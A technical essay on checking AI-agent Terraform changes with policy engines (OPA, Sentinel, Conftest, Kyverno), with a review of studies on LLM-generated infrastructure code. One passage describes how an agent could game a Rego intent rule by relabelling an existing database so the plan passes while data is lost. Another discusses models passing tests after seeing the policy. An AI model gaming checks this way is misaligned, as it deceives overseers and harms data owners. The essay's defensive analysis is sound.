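deny contains msg if {
  some rc in input.plan.resource_changes
  rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in rc.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s: this plan deletes a database", [rc.address])
}
```

The `deny` line defines a set of messages. OPA tries each entry in the plan's list of resource changes as `rc` and adds a message to the set if all the lines in the braces are true, which here means that the entry is a database and its actions include "delete". The last line writes the message.

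In the shop's plan, the entry for `aws_db_instance.orders` has the actions `["delete", "create"]`, so OPA returns:

```json
["aws_db_instance.orders: this plan deletes a database"]
```

The run stops, so the orders are not lost. If the edit had only added storage, the action would have been "update" and the set would have been empty.

Searching for the word "delete" is safer than listing whole combinations of actions, because HashiCorp may add combinations in later versions. One of HashiCorp's sample rules, which limits database size, uses a list of combinations. It checks only databases that Terraform will create, update or leave alone, so it misses an oversized database that replaces an existing one. The rule's description also gives 128 GB as the maximum, but its code rejects every size except 128 GB.

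The deletion rule treats an empty test database the same as one full of orders, and it doesn't cover Aurora clusters because they have a different resource type.

### When missing data lets a plan through

A Rego expression is undefined if it refers to something the input doesn't contain. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* notes that this applies even to `!=` comparisons. If a line in a rule is undefined, the rule produces no result, which for a deny rule means no violation.

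Suppose the shop requires its databases to use the company's own encryption key. An obvious condition would be:

```rego
rc.change.after.kms_key_id != data.shop.database_key
```

The right-hand side comes from a file of company settings that OPA loads with the rules. The agent's edit doesn't name a key, so AWS will pick its default key during apply. Until then the value is unknown, so the plan leaves it out of `after`. OPA has nothing to compare with the company's key, so the rule doesn't fire and the plan passes it, even though the new database will have the wrong key.

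A safer version requires the plan to show the right key:

```rego
package terraform.database_keys

deny contains msg if {
  some rc in input.plan.resource_changes
  rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
  rc.change.actions != ["delete"]
  not rc.change.after.kms_key_id == data.shop.database_key
  msg := sprintf("%s: company key not confirmed", [rc.address])
}
```

`not` succeeds when the expression after it is false or undefined, so an unknown key now produces a violation. The line about actions exempts plain deletions, which have no `after` values to check. This version also rejects every database if somebody forgets to load the settings file, whereas the `!=` version would have accepted them all.

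This raises a false alarm when one plan creates both the company key and the database, because the key has no identifier yet. The team can apply the key first, or write a separate rule that looks in `after_unknown` and sends such plans to a person. The lookup must also handle blocks that are entirely unknown. In the forum thread *JSON plan output data missing?*, a user found that when everything in a disk's block was unknown, the JSON marked the whole block `true` and omitted the arguments inside it. A rule searching there for an unknown `encrypted` argument would find nothing.

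A deny rule can also fail because its message refers to a missing value. Open Policy Agent's documentation includes a rule that returns nothing because its `sprintf` message uses a missing username, even though the rule's conditions never use it. Similarly, if someone added the new database's address to the shop's deletion message, the rule would miss the replacement it caught before, because that address is unknown until apply. Open Policy Agent now recommends interpolated strings, which print `<undefined>` in place of the missing value and let the rule continue.

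A rule can also approve every plan because it reads the wrong path. HCP Terraform puts the changes in `input.plan.resource_changes`, but a plan file directly from Terraform has them in `input.resource_changes`. The shop's rule would approve everything if someone copied it unchanged into a pipeline that uses the raw file.

Rules that grant permission can reverse this behaviour. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* shows an `allow` rule that defaults to false, so missing fields lead to a refusal. A common mistake in these rules is to allow a plan if *some* change isn't a deletion, which approves any plan with one harmless change. The author needs Rego's `every` keyword instead, to check that none of the changes is a deletion.

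### Enforcement levels in HCP Terraform

Sentinel, HashiCorp's alternative to OPA, has its own language, and its rules can read the plan, the state and the configuration. A Sentinel rule defines only the requirement. According to HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*, the operator decides separately what happens when the rule fails.

HashiCorp added a third option, Terraform policy, whose rules use the same HCL language as the configuration. HashiCorp's *Changelog* (2026) dates its general availability to 27 October 2026. HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* gives the levels for all three:

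| Framework | Only warns | Stops the run, but a person may override | Stops the run until someone fixes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | advisory | soft mandatory | hard mandatory |
| OPA | advisory | mandatory | none |
| Terraform policy | advisory | mandatory overridable | mandatory |

A mandatory rule is weaker in OPA than in Terraform policy, because anyone with the Manage Policy Overrides permission can let a run continue after a mandatory OPA rule fails. Sentinel's strictest level, hard mandatory, also has an exception, because an option on the policy set allows overrides of every rule in it.

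Since May 2026, organisation owners have been able to let the teams that manage projects override soft mandatory rules. Those teams then do not have to wait for a central group, but the people who want a change may also be able to override the rule it breaks. HashiCorp argues that an agent without policy-admin or override permissions cannot bypass mandatory enforcement. This claim depends on which token the agent has, and it covers only changes that go through HCP Terraform.

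### Conftest and Kubernetes admission rules

Teams without HCP Terraform can run the same kind of Rego rule with Conftest, a command-line tool for testing structured files. A pipeline typically saves a plan, converts it to JSON, runs Conftest on the JSON, and applies the saved plan only if Conftest succeeds. A failed `deny` or `violation` rule gives an exit code of 1, which normally stops the pipeline. A `warn` rule doesn't affect the exit code unless the team adds `--fail-on-warn`. Conftest has no override button, and whoever controls the pipeline decides whether a failure blocks apply and whether Conftest runs at all.

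Kubernetes can enforce rules later, when a request to change an object reaches the cluster's API server. These admission rules apply to changes made by a person at a terminal as well as by a pipeline. Gatekeeper, which brings OPA to Kubernetes, rejects violations by default. Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations* describes two milder settings that admit the object anyway. The `warn` setting sends a message to whoever submitted the object, while `dryrun` only records the violation. A team can also set one rule to deny violations in tests before deployment but only warn at admission, which is useful while the rule is new.

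Kyverno, another policy engine for Kubernetes, uses short expressions in the language CEL. The example in Kyverno's *ValidatingPolicy* requires an `environment` label on every pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers) and denies requests to create or update a pod without one. The policy doesn't check deletions, so a team that wanted to protect objects from deletion would have to add that operation.

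Unlike HCP Terraform, neither tool pauses for an approver. To get a rejected object through, someone with sufficient rights in the cluster has to change the rule or its setting, or grant an exception.

### What a plan can tell a rule

Rules that forbid actions or require arguments are the easiest to write, because the plan lists both actions and arguments. Rules about regions take a little more work. The plan's configuration section contains the provider's region if the file states it as a constant. If the region comes from a variable, that section contains only a reference, and the rule has to look up the value elsewhere in the plan.

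A rule can also require approved modules, since the plan includes each module's source. But OPA and Sentinel run after Terraform has downloaded the modules, according to HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks*. Terraform policy can block an unapproved module before the download, which matters if the module might contain malicious code.

A rule that limits cost needs a price estimate, which a Terraform plan doesn't contain. HCP Terraform can supply one, but only to Sentinel rules running in a mode called policy checks. OPA rules in HCP Terraform can cap server size instead, as a rough substitute for a cost limit.

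A team could also write rules that use information about the run, for example to reject plans that skipped the refresh, were narrowed with `-target`, or came from workspaces with auto-apply turned on.

Rules can weigh changes instead of banning them. The policy in Open Policy Agent's Terraform tutorial scores each plan and approves it automatically if the total is below 30 and no access permissions change. Creating an auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) adds 10 points and deleting one adds 100, while creating a single server adds 1 and deleting it adds 10. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes. Adding two more groups raises the score to 31, so the plan is not approved automatically.

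The shop's plan would score zero because the tutorial gives databases no weight, so the policy would approve replacing the orders database. The check on permissions doesn't work either, because it looks for resources of type `aws_iam`, but the AWS provider's types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`. The tutorial is presumably short on purpose, but a team that copied its policy would automatically approve the kinds of change it most wanted to review.

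Some rules need facts that no plan contains, such as how many orders are in a database or whether last night's backup works. Others depend on links between resources. For example, a rule that every storage bucket must have versioning has to match each bucket with a separate versioning resource. HashiCorp warns that Sentinel's results can be unpredictable when the value linking the two is unknown.

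OPA and Sentinel in HCP Terraform also can't query the cloud while they evaluate a rule, so a list of approved server images has to be in the policy or its settings, and someone has to keep it current. Terraform policy can look up such lists through the provider. It can also check values that become known only during apply, but HashiCorp's *Terraform policy* states that rules that check these values run after the change. A violation then produces a notice, and a person has to repair the infrastructure.

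### Testing the rules

Rego's `with` keyword replaces the input for one expression, so a test can give a rule a made-up plan. A sample test in HashiCorp's documentation, for a rule against auto-apply, passes for the wrong reason. The rule puts the workspace's name in its message, but the test's input has no name, so the rule doesn't fire and `deny` is an empty set. The test still passes because it checks only that `deny` is neither false nor undefined.

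A better test counts the violations:

```rego
package terraform.databases

test_replacement_is_denied if {
  count(deny) == 1 with input as {"plan": {"resource_changes": [{
    "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
    "type": "aws_db_instance",
    "change": {"actions": ["delete", "create"]}
  }]}}
}
```

The shop would also want to test that a harmless update produces no violations, and to test the key rule with the key missing. Data exported from a real plan is better for these tests than an invented example because it has the gaps that cause problems.

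Large organisations treat the rules much like other software. HashiCorp's *Fannie Mae's process for developing policy as code with Terraform Enterprise* describes more than 450 Sentinel policies at the American mortgage company. Each starts as a written specification of the resource type, arguments, allowed values and enforcement level. Colleagues and the information security team review the code. Every change triggers the tests for all policies, because an edit to a shared function can unintentionally break other policies. The account is a customer story on a vendor's site and doesn't report how many bad changes the policies stopped.

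### Exceptions

The shop will eventually want to retire a database, and its rule will block the plan. If the rule allows overrides, an authorised person can let that one run proceed. HCP Terraform also lets a team exclude a whole project or workspace from a policy set, which is convenient for test systems but means that none of the set's rules apply there.

Conftest's exceptions are also written in Rego. Conftest's *Exceptions* gives an example in which containers may not run as root, the user with unrestricted permissions, except in a deployment named `can-run-as-root`. Conftest counts exceptions separately in its summary, so a reviewer can notice them. But this exception depends only on the deployment's name, so anyone who can choose that name can use it. Similarly, an exception that allowed a planned deletion of `aws_db_instance.orders` would also permit a later accidental one, unless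 somebody removed the exception after the planned deletion.

Kyverno stores exceptions as separate objects in the cluster. Its November 2025 release added finer-grained exceptions for its newer policy types (Kyverno, 2025), so teams have less need to exempt an object from a whole policy to excuse one detail.

### How a rule set ages

Rules refer to resource types and arguments by name, and providers change those names. Version 4 of the AWS provider, for example, moved a storage bucket's encryption settings into a separate resource type. After such a change, a `!=` rule that reads the old argument may find nothing and pass every bucket, while a `not` rule may reject encrypted buckets. Someone will at least investigate the wrongful rejections. New resource types cause a problem that is harder to notice, because no existing rule mentions them.

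Vendors can do some of this work. HCP Terraform offers prewritten policies for common security standards and notifies customers when a newer version is available, but the customer still has to review and install it.

The policy languages also change. OPA 1.0, released in December 2024, broke some older Rego syntax, and HashiCorp's sample rules for HCP Terraform still use the older style. Sentinel and OPA rules don't run in Terraform policy unless someone rewrites them in HCL. In August 2026, Kyverno (2026) deprecated its original policy type, `ClusterPolicy`, and the old format for exceptions. It planned to remove both in the next version, expected in November. For this change, the Big Bang team, which maintains a platform for the US military, had about 50 policies to convert and opened a separate issue for each (*Add support for new Kyverno policy types before October 2026 EOL*).

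New and converted rules can block work that used to pass. A routine change to an old system, for example, could fail because of a requirement newer than the system. Fannie Mae therefore starts most new policies as advisory and makes them hard mandatory once enough deployments comply. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* likewise recommends switching Gatekeeper rules from `deny` to `warn` or `dryrun` when testing them or upgrading a platform. Until someone switches them back, those rules report forbidden changes without stopping them.

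## Which defects are caught, and which pass every check?

The shop's edit passed schema validation, the linter and both scanners, and only the plan showed that Terraform would delete the database. Other defects show up earlier or later, and some pass every check. The table lists ten kinds of defect and the earliest check that can catch each one. Often that check works only if someone writes a rule beforehand or reads the output afterwards.

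| Defect | Earliest check that can catch it | What still gets through | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax errors | Schema validation | Almost nothing | Measured |
| Invented arguments | Schema validation | Real arguments with unsuitable values | Measured |
| Broken references | Schema validation | Variables without a value, which fail at the plan | Measured |
| Provider constraints across resources | A policy rule, if someone has written it; otherwise apply | A few violations that apply reports as a success | Measured on Azure |
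| Insecure settings | Security scanner | Anything outside its catalogue | Findings measured, misses not |
| Destructive replacement | Plan | Replacements that nobody notices or forbids | Reasoned |
| Account limits and permissions | Apply; for some quotas, CloudFormation's validation | Excessive permissions, which cause no error | Reasoned |
| Wrong state | Plan | Gaps that the reader has no reason to suspect | Mostly reasoned |
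| Runtime behaviour | Tests or monitoring after apply | Faults that nobody tests for | Measured on other tools |
| Misread intent | Tests or rules written for that request | Whatever the requester left unsaid | Measured against written rules |

"Measured" means researchers counted such defects. "Reasoned" means the row follows from the tools' documentation and individual cases, such as the forum threads about replaced databases.

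### Errors against the schema

Most of the errors in a model's first draft violate the provider's schema, at least for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 458 requests for AWS infrastructure from *IaC-Eval*, a benchmark by Kon, Liu and colleagues (2024). They ran Terraform's plan on each configuration against LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS on a local machine. The plan failed for 288 configurations, and the logs contained 774 errors.

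The researchers classified each error in two ways, first by the kind of rule the configuration broke. Violations of the provider's schema accounted for 731 errors, or 94.5%. Another 31 were runtime errors, such as references to missing files, and only 12 broke Terraform's syntax. The largest groups of schema errors were arguments that the schema doesn't allow (326), missing required arguments (140) and unsupported blocks (104). In 44 cases the model used a resource type that doesn't exist.

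The paper's second dimension is what the model did wrong. In 503 cases it wrote something untrue about the provider (factual incorrectness), and in 205 it left out something necessary (incompleteness). In 54, parts of the configuration conflicted with one another or with their context (contextual reasoning failure), and in 12 the structure was faulty (structural deficit). For example, using an argument that doesn't exist and omitting a required one are both schema errors, but the first counts as factual incorrectness and the second as incompleteness.

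Nekrasov and colleagues searched the AWS provider's changelog from 2017 to April 2025 to see whether any of the rejected names had once been valid. They traced only 17 of the 326 disallowed arguments, 2 of the 104 unsupported blocks and none of the 44 resource types to a deprecation. They classified the rest as hallucinated, meaning they had apparently never existed.

This probably overstates how much the model invented, because the method counts any name without a deprecation notice as hallucinated, even a real argument in the wrong place. One of the paper's sample errors is for `set_identifier` in a DNS record. AWS's DNS records support that argument, so the model presumably put it in the wrong block.

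Vargas and colleagues found more outdated syntax in their 2026 tests, but schema validation rejects invented and outdated names alike.

The same study shows that many configurations pass validation but still fail to produce a plan. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of valid configurations, 85%, but only 73% of those produced a plan. Only 26% of CodeLlama 13B's configurations were valid, but 94% of those produced a plan, perhaps because only its simplest attempts passed validation.

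Most of the plan failures came from variables without values. These failures became more common when Vargas and colleagues added an example of a secure configuration to the prompt, because the example declared variables without defaults and the models copied this. The number of successful plans fell by 37 for Claude Opus 4, 51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52 for GPT-5.4, out of 255 attempts each.

### Constraints between resources

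Azure requires a virtual machine and its network card to be in the same region. A Terraform file that puts them in different regions satisfies the schema, because each region is valid on its own.

*Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) describes Zodiac, a tool for discovering such rules. Zodiac looked for patterns in about 6,000 public Terraform projects for Azure, such as connected machines and network cards always sharing a region. Statistical filters removed weak candidates, and GPT-4 supplied some missing details, such as how many network cards a machine of a given size can have.

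For each remaining candidate rule, Zodiac then deployed two similar configurations to the real cloud, one that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. A rule passed if the first deployment succeeded and the second failed. Of about 9,800 initial candidates, 510 became validated rules.

The researchers ran Terraform's own validation on about 500 of the rule-breaking configurations. It flagged 11.74% of them, mostly for unrelated syntax problems, and only about 4% for a violation that would stop the deployment. Checkov flagged 66%, but it looks for security problems, not deployment failures. A scanner can therefore reject a configuration that won't deploy without detecting why.

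About three quarters of the violations appeared when Terraform sent Azure a request to create the resource. Another 8% appeared while Terraform was waiting for a slow resource to finish, and 6% when Azure reported that the resource already existed. The provider plug-in caught 9% before sending the request, but the deployment had already started. In the remaining 2.4%, Terraform reported success although the result didn't match the configuration, typically because one new resource had overridden another.

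These percentages come from test cases that Zodiac built to break known rules, so they don't show how often engineers or models make such mistakes. Zodiac found violations in 85 (2%) of the public repositories it checked. It also found four faulty examples in the documentation of Terraform's Azure provider, and the maintainers corrected them.

One of those examples gave an application gateway a "Basic" IP address where Azure requires a "Standard" one. Changing only that word would have broken another rule, because a Standard address can't use dynamic allocation. An agent that fixed only the first error would have discovered the second after another failed deployment.

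Defects found late can also take a lot of work to fix. If two networks have overlapping address ranges, Azure can create both and fill them with resources before it rejects the connection between them. Azure doesn't allow most direct changes to a network's range, so the engineer may have to rebuild a network and everything in it.

A policy rule can often check a known constraint before apply. Zodiac's rules covered 52 Azure resource types as they were in 2024.

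### Insecure settings

Scanners find many violations in model-written configurations. The earlier range of five to fifteen Checkov violations per script comes from *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, a 2026 Mitsubishi Electric study by Hase, Wang and colleagues. They gave the 458 IaC-Eval tasks to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had up to five attempts to pass validation, and Checkov then scanned the last version with its default rules.

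About 70% of the violations were in Checkov's two lowest severity levels, and none were critical. GPT-5-mini had the most violations, 3,925, of which 935, or about two per task, were of medium or high severity.

CodeLlama 7B had the fewest violations, 2,227, but it isn't necessarily the safest choice. Models that created more kinds of resource had more violations, since more rules applied to their files. Checkov also can't scan a file that it can't parse, so broken files can lower a model's count.

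Vargas and colleagues point out a similar limitation in their own benchmark, where only valid configurations reached the scanners. Validation failures were concentrated in complex tasks involving encryption and network logs, which were also the most relevant to security. The scanner results therefore provide little evidence of how secure those designs would have been after someone fixed the references.

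Passing the validator was a poor predictor of passing the scanner. WizardCoder 33B produced valid configurations 78% of the time, but none of them passed Checkov. When the prompt named the required rules, even Claude Opus 4, the best of the seven models, passed Checkov in only 23% of the valid cases compared, though it passed Trivy in 93%.

Neither study shows how many security flaws the scanners missed. Counting them would require an independent search for flaws, either by security experts or through attacks on a running copy of the system.

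### Changes to a live system

The plan is the first standard check that takes existing resources into account. A team could write a check that runs before the plan, compares the old and new files, and flags any edit to an argument that Terraform can't update in place. It would have caught the shop's new line, but it would also have flagged the same edit to a database that nobody had built yet.

The model experiments in this section can't show how often agents make this mistake, because Nekrasov, Hase, Vargas and their colleagues all asked the models for new infrastructure, so Terraform had nothing to replace.

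The row on account limits is also based on inference, for a similar reason. Nekrasov and colleagues chose LocalStack partly to avoid the effects of restrictions in individual AWS accounts. This made their experiment easier to repeat, but it also meant that a used-up quota or a missing permission couldn't cause a failure. Hase and colleagues give the example of a configuration that requests a service in Japan, where the provider doesn't offer it. A validator may accept the configuration, and the error then appears during deployment.

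A trial deployment, as in the experimental system IaCGen, can expose such problems. Hase and colleagues warn that trials are risky because public clouds don't usually offer an isolated place to test a configuration that may be insecure. A trial in a separate account runs under that account's quotas and permissions, which may differ from those in production.

Missing permissions at least produce an error. If a configuration gives an application too many permissions, the application still works, and the problem remains until a scanner, a policy rule or a reviewer catches it.

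Wrong state can appear in the plan as unexpected creations or deletions, but a reader has to know what should be there to notice them. *When Your Infrastructure Is a Buggy Program* (Drosos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives some indirect evidence that existing conditions matter. It examined 360 bugs in code for Ansible, Puppet and Chef, three older tools that mainly configure software on individual machines. Of these bugs, 52% depended on the initial condition of the target system, so a test on a fresh machine could easily miss them. Terraform keeps a separate state record, which can be wrong in ways this study didn't examine.

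### Runs that succeed with the wrong result

Drosos and colleagues drew their 360 bugs at random from fixed issues reported between 2011 and 2023. In 37% of cases, the run failed because a command or remote service returned an error, and in another 25% the tool's own code crashed. People notice these failures, but in another 27% of cases the run finished successfully and left the system in the wrong condition. Users discovered most of these bugs through outages or malfunctions.

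In one such case, a Puppet module installed the Redis database with a password the user chose. The run reported no error, but the module had saved the password in a file that every account on the machine could read. A check that the user had set a password would have passed.

The fault in that example was in the reusable module, not in the user's few lines. Similarly, 59% of the bugs in the sample were in the components that change the target system, roughly as Terraform's providers do. A reviewer who studied only the user's configuration would have had little chance of finding them.

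The sample includes only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed, so 27% may understate the share of silent faults. Drosos and colleagues also leave open whether their findings hold for Terraform. Terraform surely has the same general problem, because a plan describes resources and their settings, and a server can match the plan in every setting and still respond too slowly or return the wrong page.

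Teams can look for such faults with integration tests, which deploy the system and try it out. *Automated Infrastructure as Code Program Testing* (2024) describes these as notoriously slow and potentially expensive. Unit tests check the code without deploying it, but they need simulated versions of the cloud resources, and writing them can take more code than the infrastructure itself. The paper cites a finding that only 25% of infrastructure programs in ordinary programming languages had any tests, and only 1% of Pulumi programs did.

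### Misread intent

In the experiment by Nekrasov and colleagues, 170 configurations passed the technical checks, but 46 of them broke the benchmark's written rule for their task, which describes what the configuration should contain. The researchers classified 42 errors among these 46. The model had chosen the wrong resource in 14 cases, left out a necessary one in 12, used an outdated one in 10 and misconfigured the right resource in 6.

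One request was for a "serverless" cluster of the messaging system Kafka with three broker nodes, the servers that handle the messages. The request is arguably contradictory, because customers of the serverless version don't choose the number of brokers. GPT-4o followed the request for three brokers and created an ordinary cluster, but the rule required a serverless one.

In another case, GPT-4o created a web application environment without setting its `tier` argument to `WebServer`, which the rule required. `WebServer` is the provider's default, so AWS would probably have built the right environment anyway. At least some of the 46 failures may therefore be due more to the request or the rule than to the model.

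Nekrasov and colleagues then tried to improve the results by giving GPT-4o relevant documentation with each request. The simplest method searched the provider's documentation for similar passages. The others used a graph of resource types, their arguments and the links between them. In the best-performing version, a language model had also rewritten the graph's descriptions to make them easier to search. The last column below is the number of configurations that passed the technical checks but broke the rule for the task.

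| Documentation given to GPT-4o | Passed technical checks | Met the rule, among those that passed | Passed both | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% | 46 |
| Text search | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% | 81 |
| Graph | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% | 100 |
| Graph with rewritten descriptions | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% | 94 |

According to the paper's detailed results, the best method had a technical success rate of 83.2%, and 75.3% of the technically valid configurations also met the rule. The abstract, however, gives 75.3% as the technical success rate.

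Documentation more than doubled overall success but hardly changed the share of valid configurations that met the rule. An engineer using the improved system would therefore see far fewer error messages, but the number of wrong configurations that produced no error roughly doubled, from 46 to 94 out of 457. The extra valid configurations may have come from harder tasks, which would explain part of the increase.

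Newer models may do better. Hase and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to score how well each configuration matched its request, and most configurations from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1-codex-mini scored five out of five. But a model's overall judgement is probably a more lenient test than a fixed rule, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.1 may favour other OpenAI models.

Unit tests can also specify what a request should produce. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) used them to judge 100 changes to existing projects. The projects use AWS's Cloud Development Kit (CDK), which lets people describe infrastructure in languages such as Python and converts it into a CloudFormation template. The researchers removed a block of working code from each project and asked a model to recreate it from a description. Tests then checked the resulting template without deploying it.

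The 20 models were from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on a single attempt, with 34% of tasks fully correct, although it passed 53% of the individual tests. A second attempt with the detailed test results raised its score to 64%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 65% when it also received documentation. Tarasova and colleagues caution that these gains may be overstated, because the error messages often contained the exact values that the tests expected. In ordinary work, there is no finished template to take those values from.

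A change can pass its tests and still be unsafe, as the paper notes. One of its sample requests is for permission to perform any action in AWS's transcription service on all resources. A test can confirm that the code grants this permission, while a security scanner may well flag it as too broad. Both results would be correct, and someone would have to decide whether the application needs that much access.

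A unit test for the shop's request would probably check that the template turns on encryption for the orders database, and the agent's edit would pass. To catch the database replacement, the engineer would also have to specify that the existing orders must be kept, and the test would need access to the live system or a preview of the change.

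## Can a user's intent be written as a policy?

OPA can check a plan against an organisation's standing rules, and also against a single request if someone first translates the request into Rego. The benchmark rules that GPT-4o's configurations broke in the last section work this way. Their usefulness depends on how much of the user's intent the translation captures.

### One request as Rego

Suppose the shop's engineer asks the agent to encrypt the orders database without losing any orders. A colleague might translate that as follows:

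```rego
package shop.encrypt_orders

default meets_request := false

meets_request if {
  some rc in input.plan.resource_changes
  rc.address == "aws_db_instance.orders"
  rc.change.after.storage_encrypted == true
  not deletes_database
}

deletes_database if {
  some rc in input.plan.resource_changes
  rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in rc.change.actions
}
```

`meets_request` is true only if the plan shows encrypted storage for `aws_db_instance.orders` and deletes no database. The agent's one-line edit fails the second condition.

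But the agent could satisfy the rule and still leave the shop without its orders. In both the state and the files, it could relabel the existing database as `orders_old` and reuse the label `orders` for a new, encrypted database. The plan would contain one creation and no deletions, so it would pass. Any application server whose configuration refers to `aws_db_instance.orders` would then connect to an empty database.

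The rule can also reject a correct change. Suppose an engineer copies the data into an encrypted database, switches the applications over, and links the copy to Terraform's state under the label `orders_encrypted`. The orders are safe and encrypted, but the plan is rejected because the rule requires an encrypted `aws_db_instance.orders`.

Accepting any label would fix this, but then an encrypted test database would satisfy the rule while the orders stayed unencrypted. The colleague could keep adding conditions, but none could check that the orders are in the new database, because a plan doesn't list rows. The ban on deletions prevents only one way of losing the orders.

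### IaC-Eval's 458 specifications

Kon and colleagues applied this idea on a larger scale in IaC-Eval. They spent 1,720 hours compiling its 458 AWS tasks, each with a request in English, a Rego specification of the intent, and one example of a correct configuration. The benchmark scores a model's answer by generating a Terraform plan and using OPA to check it against the specification, without deploying anything.

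The specifications average 37.5 lines, and the longest has 205. There is usually more than one way to meet a request, so each specification should accept a range of configurations. It lists the resources a correct answer may contain, how they depend on one another, and which values their arguments may take, and any configuration that falls outside it counts as wrong.

One task is to create a database cluster with daily backups, with mornings given as an example. For the backups, the specification checks that the configuration sets `preferred_backup_window`, but allows any time of day. AWS chooses a window if the configuration doesn't set one, so a configuration without this argument could produce daily backups and still fail the check.

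The proxy also needs a role that grants it permissions. The specification checks that the role exists and that its permission policy isn't empty, but it doesn't check what the policy allows, so a role with full control of the AWS account would pass. Kon and colleagues deliberately left such details out because spelling out every dependent resource was impractical.

GPT-4 did best of the eight models tested in 2024, with a pass@1 of 19.36%, compared with 86.6% on a Python benchmark. These scores are now out of date. The paper also reports that the specifications removed about half of the false positives, meaning configurations that Terraform accepted but that didn't meet the request. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, only about 10% to 30% of those it approved were correct by the benchmark's rules.

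### Faulty rules and a repaired benchmark

When Nekrasov and colleagues ran the benchmark's reference solutions, 89% got through initialisation and only 59% completed a plan. Some of the failures may be due to age, since Kon and colleagues had tested every configuration and some of the later repairs were to outdated resources.

Nekrasov and colleagues also corrected 117 of the 458 Rego specifications, about a quarter. These contained errors or required incidental details of the reference solution. GPT-4's original score may therefore be too low, though it's unclear by how much.

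In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) published a repaired version with 186 tasks. It uses version 6 of the AWS provider and current Rego syntax, and Jouini rechecked all its reference solutions. Jouini also fixed rules that had rejected correct answers, in some cases because the rules tested values that are unknown until apply.

The smaller set looks easier, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. More than half of the original tasks had over four resources, but by Jouini's count only 27% of the new ones have four or more.

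On the repaired set, GPT-4o solved 41.4% of the tasks on the first attempt and GPT-5.4 solved 62.4%. The intent rules accounted for 18 of GPT-4o's 109 failures and 28 of GPT-5.4's 70. As models make fewer schema errors, more of their answers reach the intent rules, so a faulty rule distorts the score more.

### Showing the model the rules

In July 2026, Jouini reported an experiment that tested GPT-4o with and without the full Rego policy for the task in its prompt. In both versions, the model could look up provider documentation and retry up to three times using the validators' error messages.

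| Result for 186 tasks | Request only | Request and Rego policy |
|---|---|---|
| Passed everything | 157 (84.4%) | 173 (93.0%) |
| Failed schema validation | 8 | 1 |
| Failed at the plan | 7 | 9 |
| Failed the policy | 14 | 3 |

Jouini's explanation is that the requests left out information the model needed. Of the 14 policy failures, 11 disappeared once the model could see the policy. The rules behind those 11 required particular resource labels, such as `example` for a storage bucket, that were not in the requests. An engineer could not have guessed them either. These labels exist only in Terraform, so they don't affect the infrastructure.

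The other three failures came from faulty rules. Two contradicted themselves, and one looked in the wrong place in the plan. None of the 14 is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o misunderstood a request. (Jouini gives a corrected score of 96.2% without the three faulty tasks, but removing them leaves 173 passes out of 183, or 94.5%.)

A less favorable explanation is that the policy gave the model the test criteria in advance. Six tasks that had failed schema validation also passed once the model had the policy, and a missing label can't explain a schema error. The policy names the resource types and arguments that belong in the answer, so it probably outlined the solution. Jouini acknowledges this "policy leakage" and presents the experiment as a diagnosis, not as a method to deploy.

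Both explanations seem right. The omitted labels account for most of the policy failures. The 93.0% is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o understands requests, because the same rules served as both the hint and the test. A better experiment would show the model one set of rules and score its output against a second set, based on the same request but written independently.

In ordinary work, it makes sense to show an agent the company's standing rules. If the company requires its own encryption key, for example, the agent can't guess the key's identifier, and human engineers get to read the rule too. Showing the agent a rule that stands in for the user's request is riskier, because an agent that reads `meets_request` has all the information it needs to find the relabelling trick.

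### Asking for what the request left out

People's requests usually omit more than resource labels. In *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026), Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues had three experts rate 100 requests from IaC-Eval. The requests scored only 0.25 for naturalness and 0.24 for ambiguity on a scale from 0 to 1. They read more like technical specifications than a colleague's requests.

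The researchers had a language model rewrite 300 of the requests. For example, a request for a weighted routing policy between two database replicas became a complaint that the database was slow for users in other regions, which many designs could address. About 90% of the configurations generated in their experiments passed Terraform's validation, whether or not they matched the intended design.

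Their remedy is to ask the user questions. A model drafts several designs, and a program compares their resources, connections and settings. The program picks a difference that divides the drafts evenly, and the model turns it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the network needs a NAT gateway, which lets private servers reach the internet. The program discards the drafts that conflict with the answer and repeats the process. With 5, 10 or 15 questions, the final designs were closer in structure to the reference design than those from the other methods tested.

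In the experiment, though, a language model answered the questions in place of human users, using the reference configuration. A real customer may not know whether she needs a NAT gateway. The method can also generate questions only about points where the drafts differ. If every draft for the shop adds `storage_encrypted = true` to the same block, it won't generate a question about the existing orders.

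### Rules written by a model

IaC-Eval's 1,720 hours come to nearly four hours per task, which is probably longer than most engineers would spend on the configuration itself. An alternative is to have a model write the rules. TerraFormer, a model fine-tuned to write Terraform, learned partly from generated policies.

Several 2026 studies tested how well models turn sentences into access-control rules for applications. These rules state who may do what to which data, and they don't examine Terraform plans. A typical input, "Nurses are allowed to read prescriptions", is already close to a rule. Infrastructure requests are usually less tidy, so models may do worse on them.

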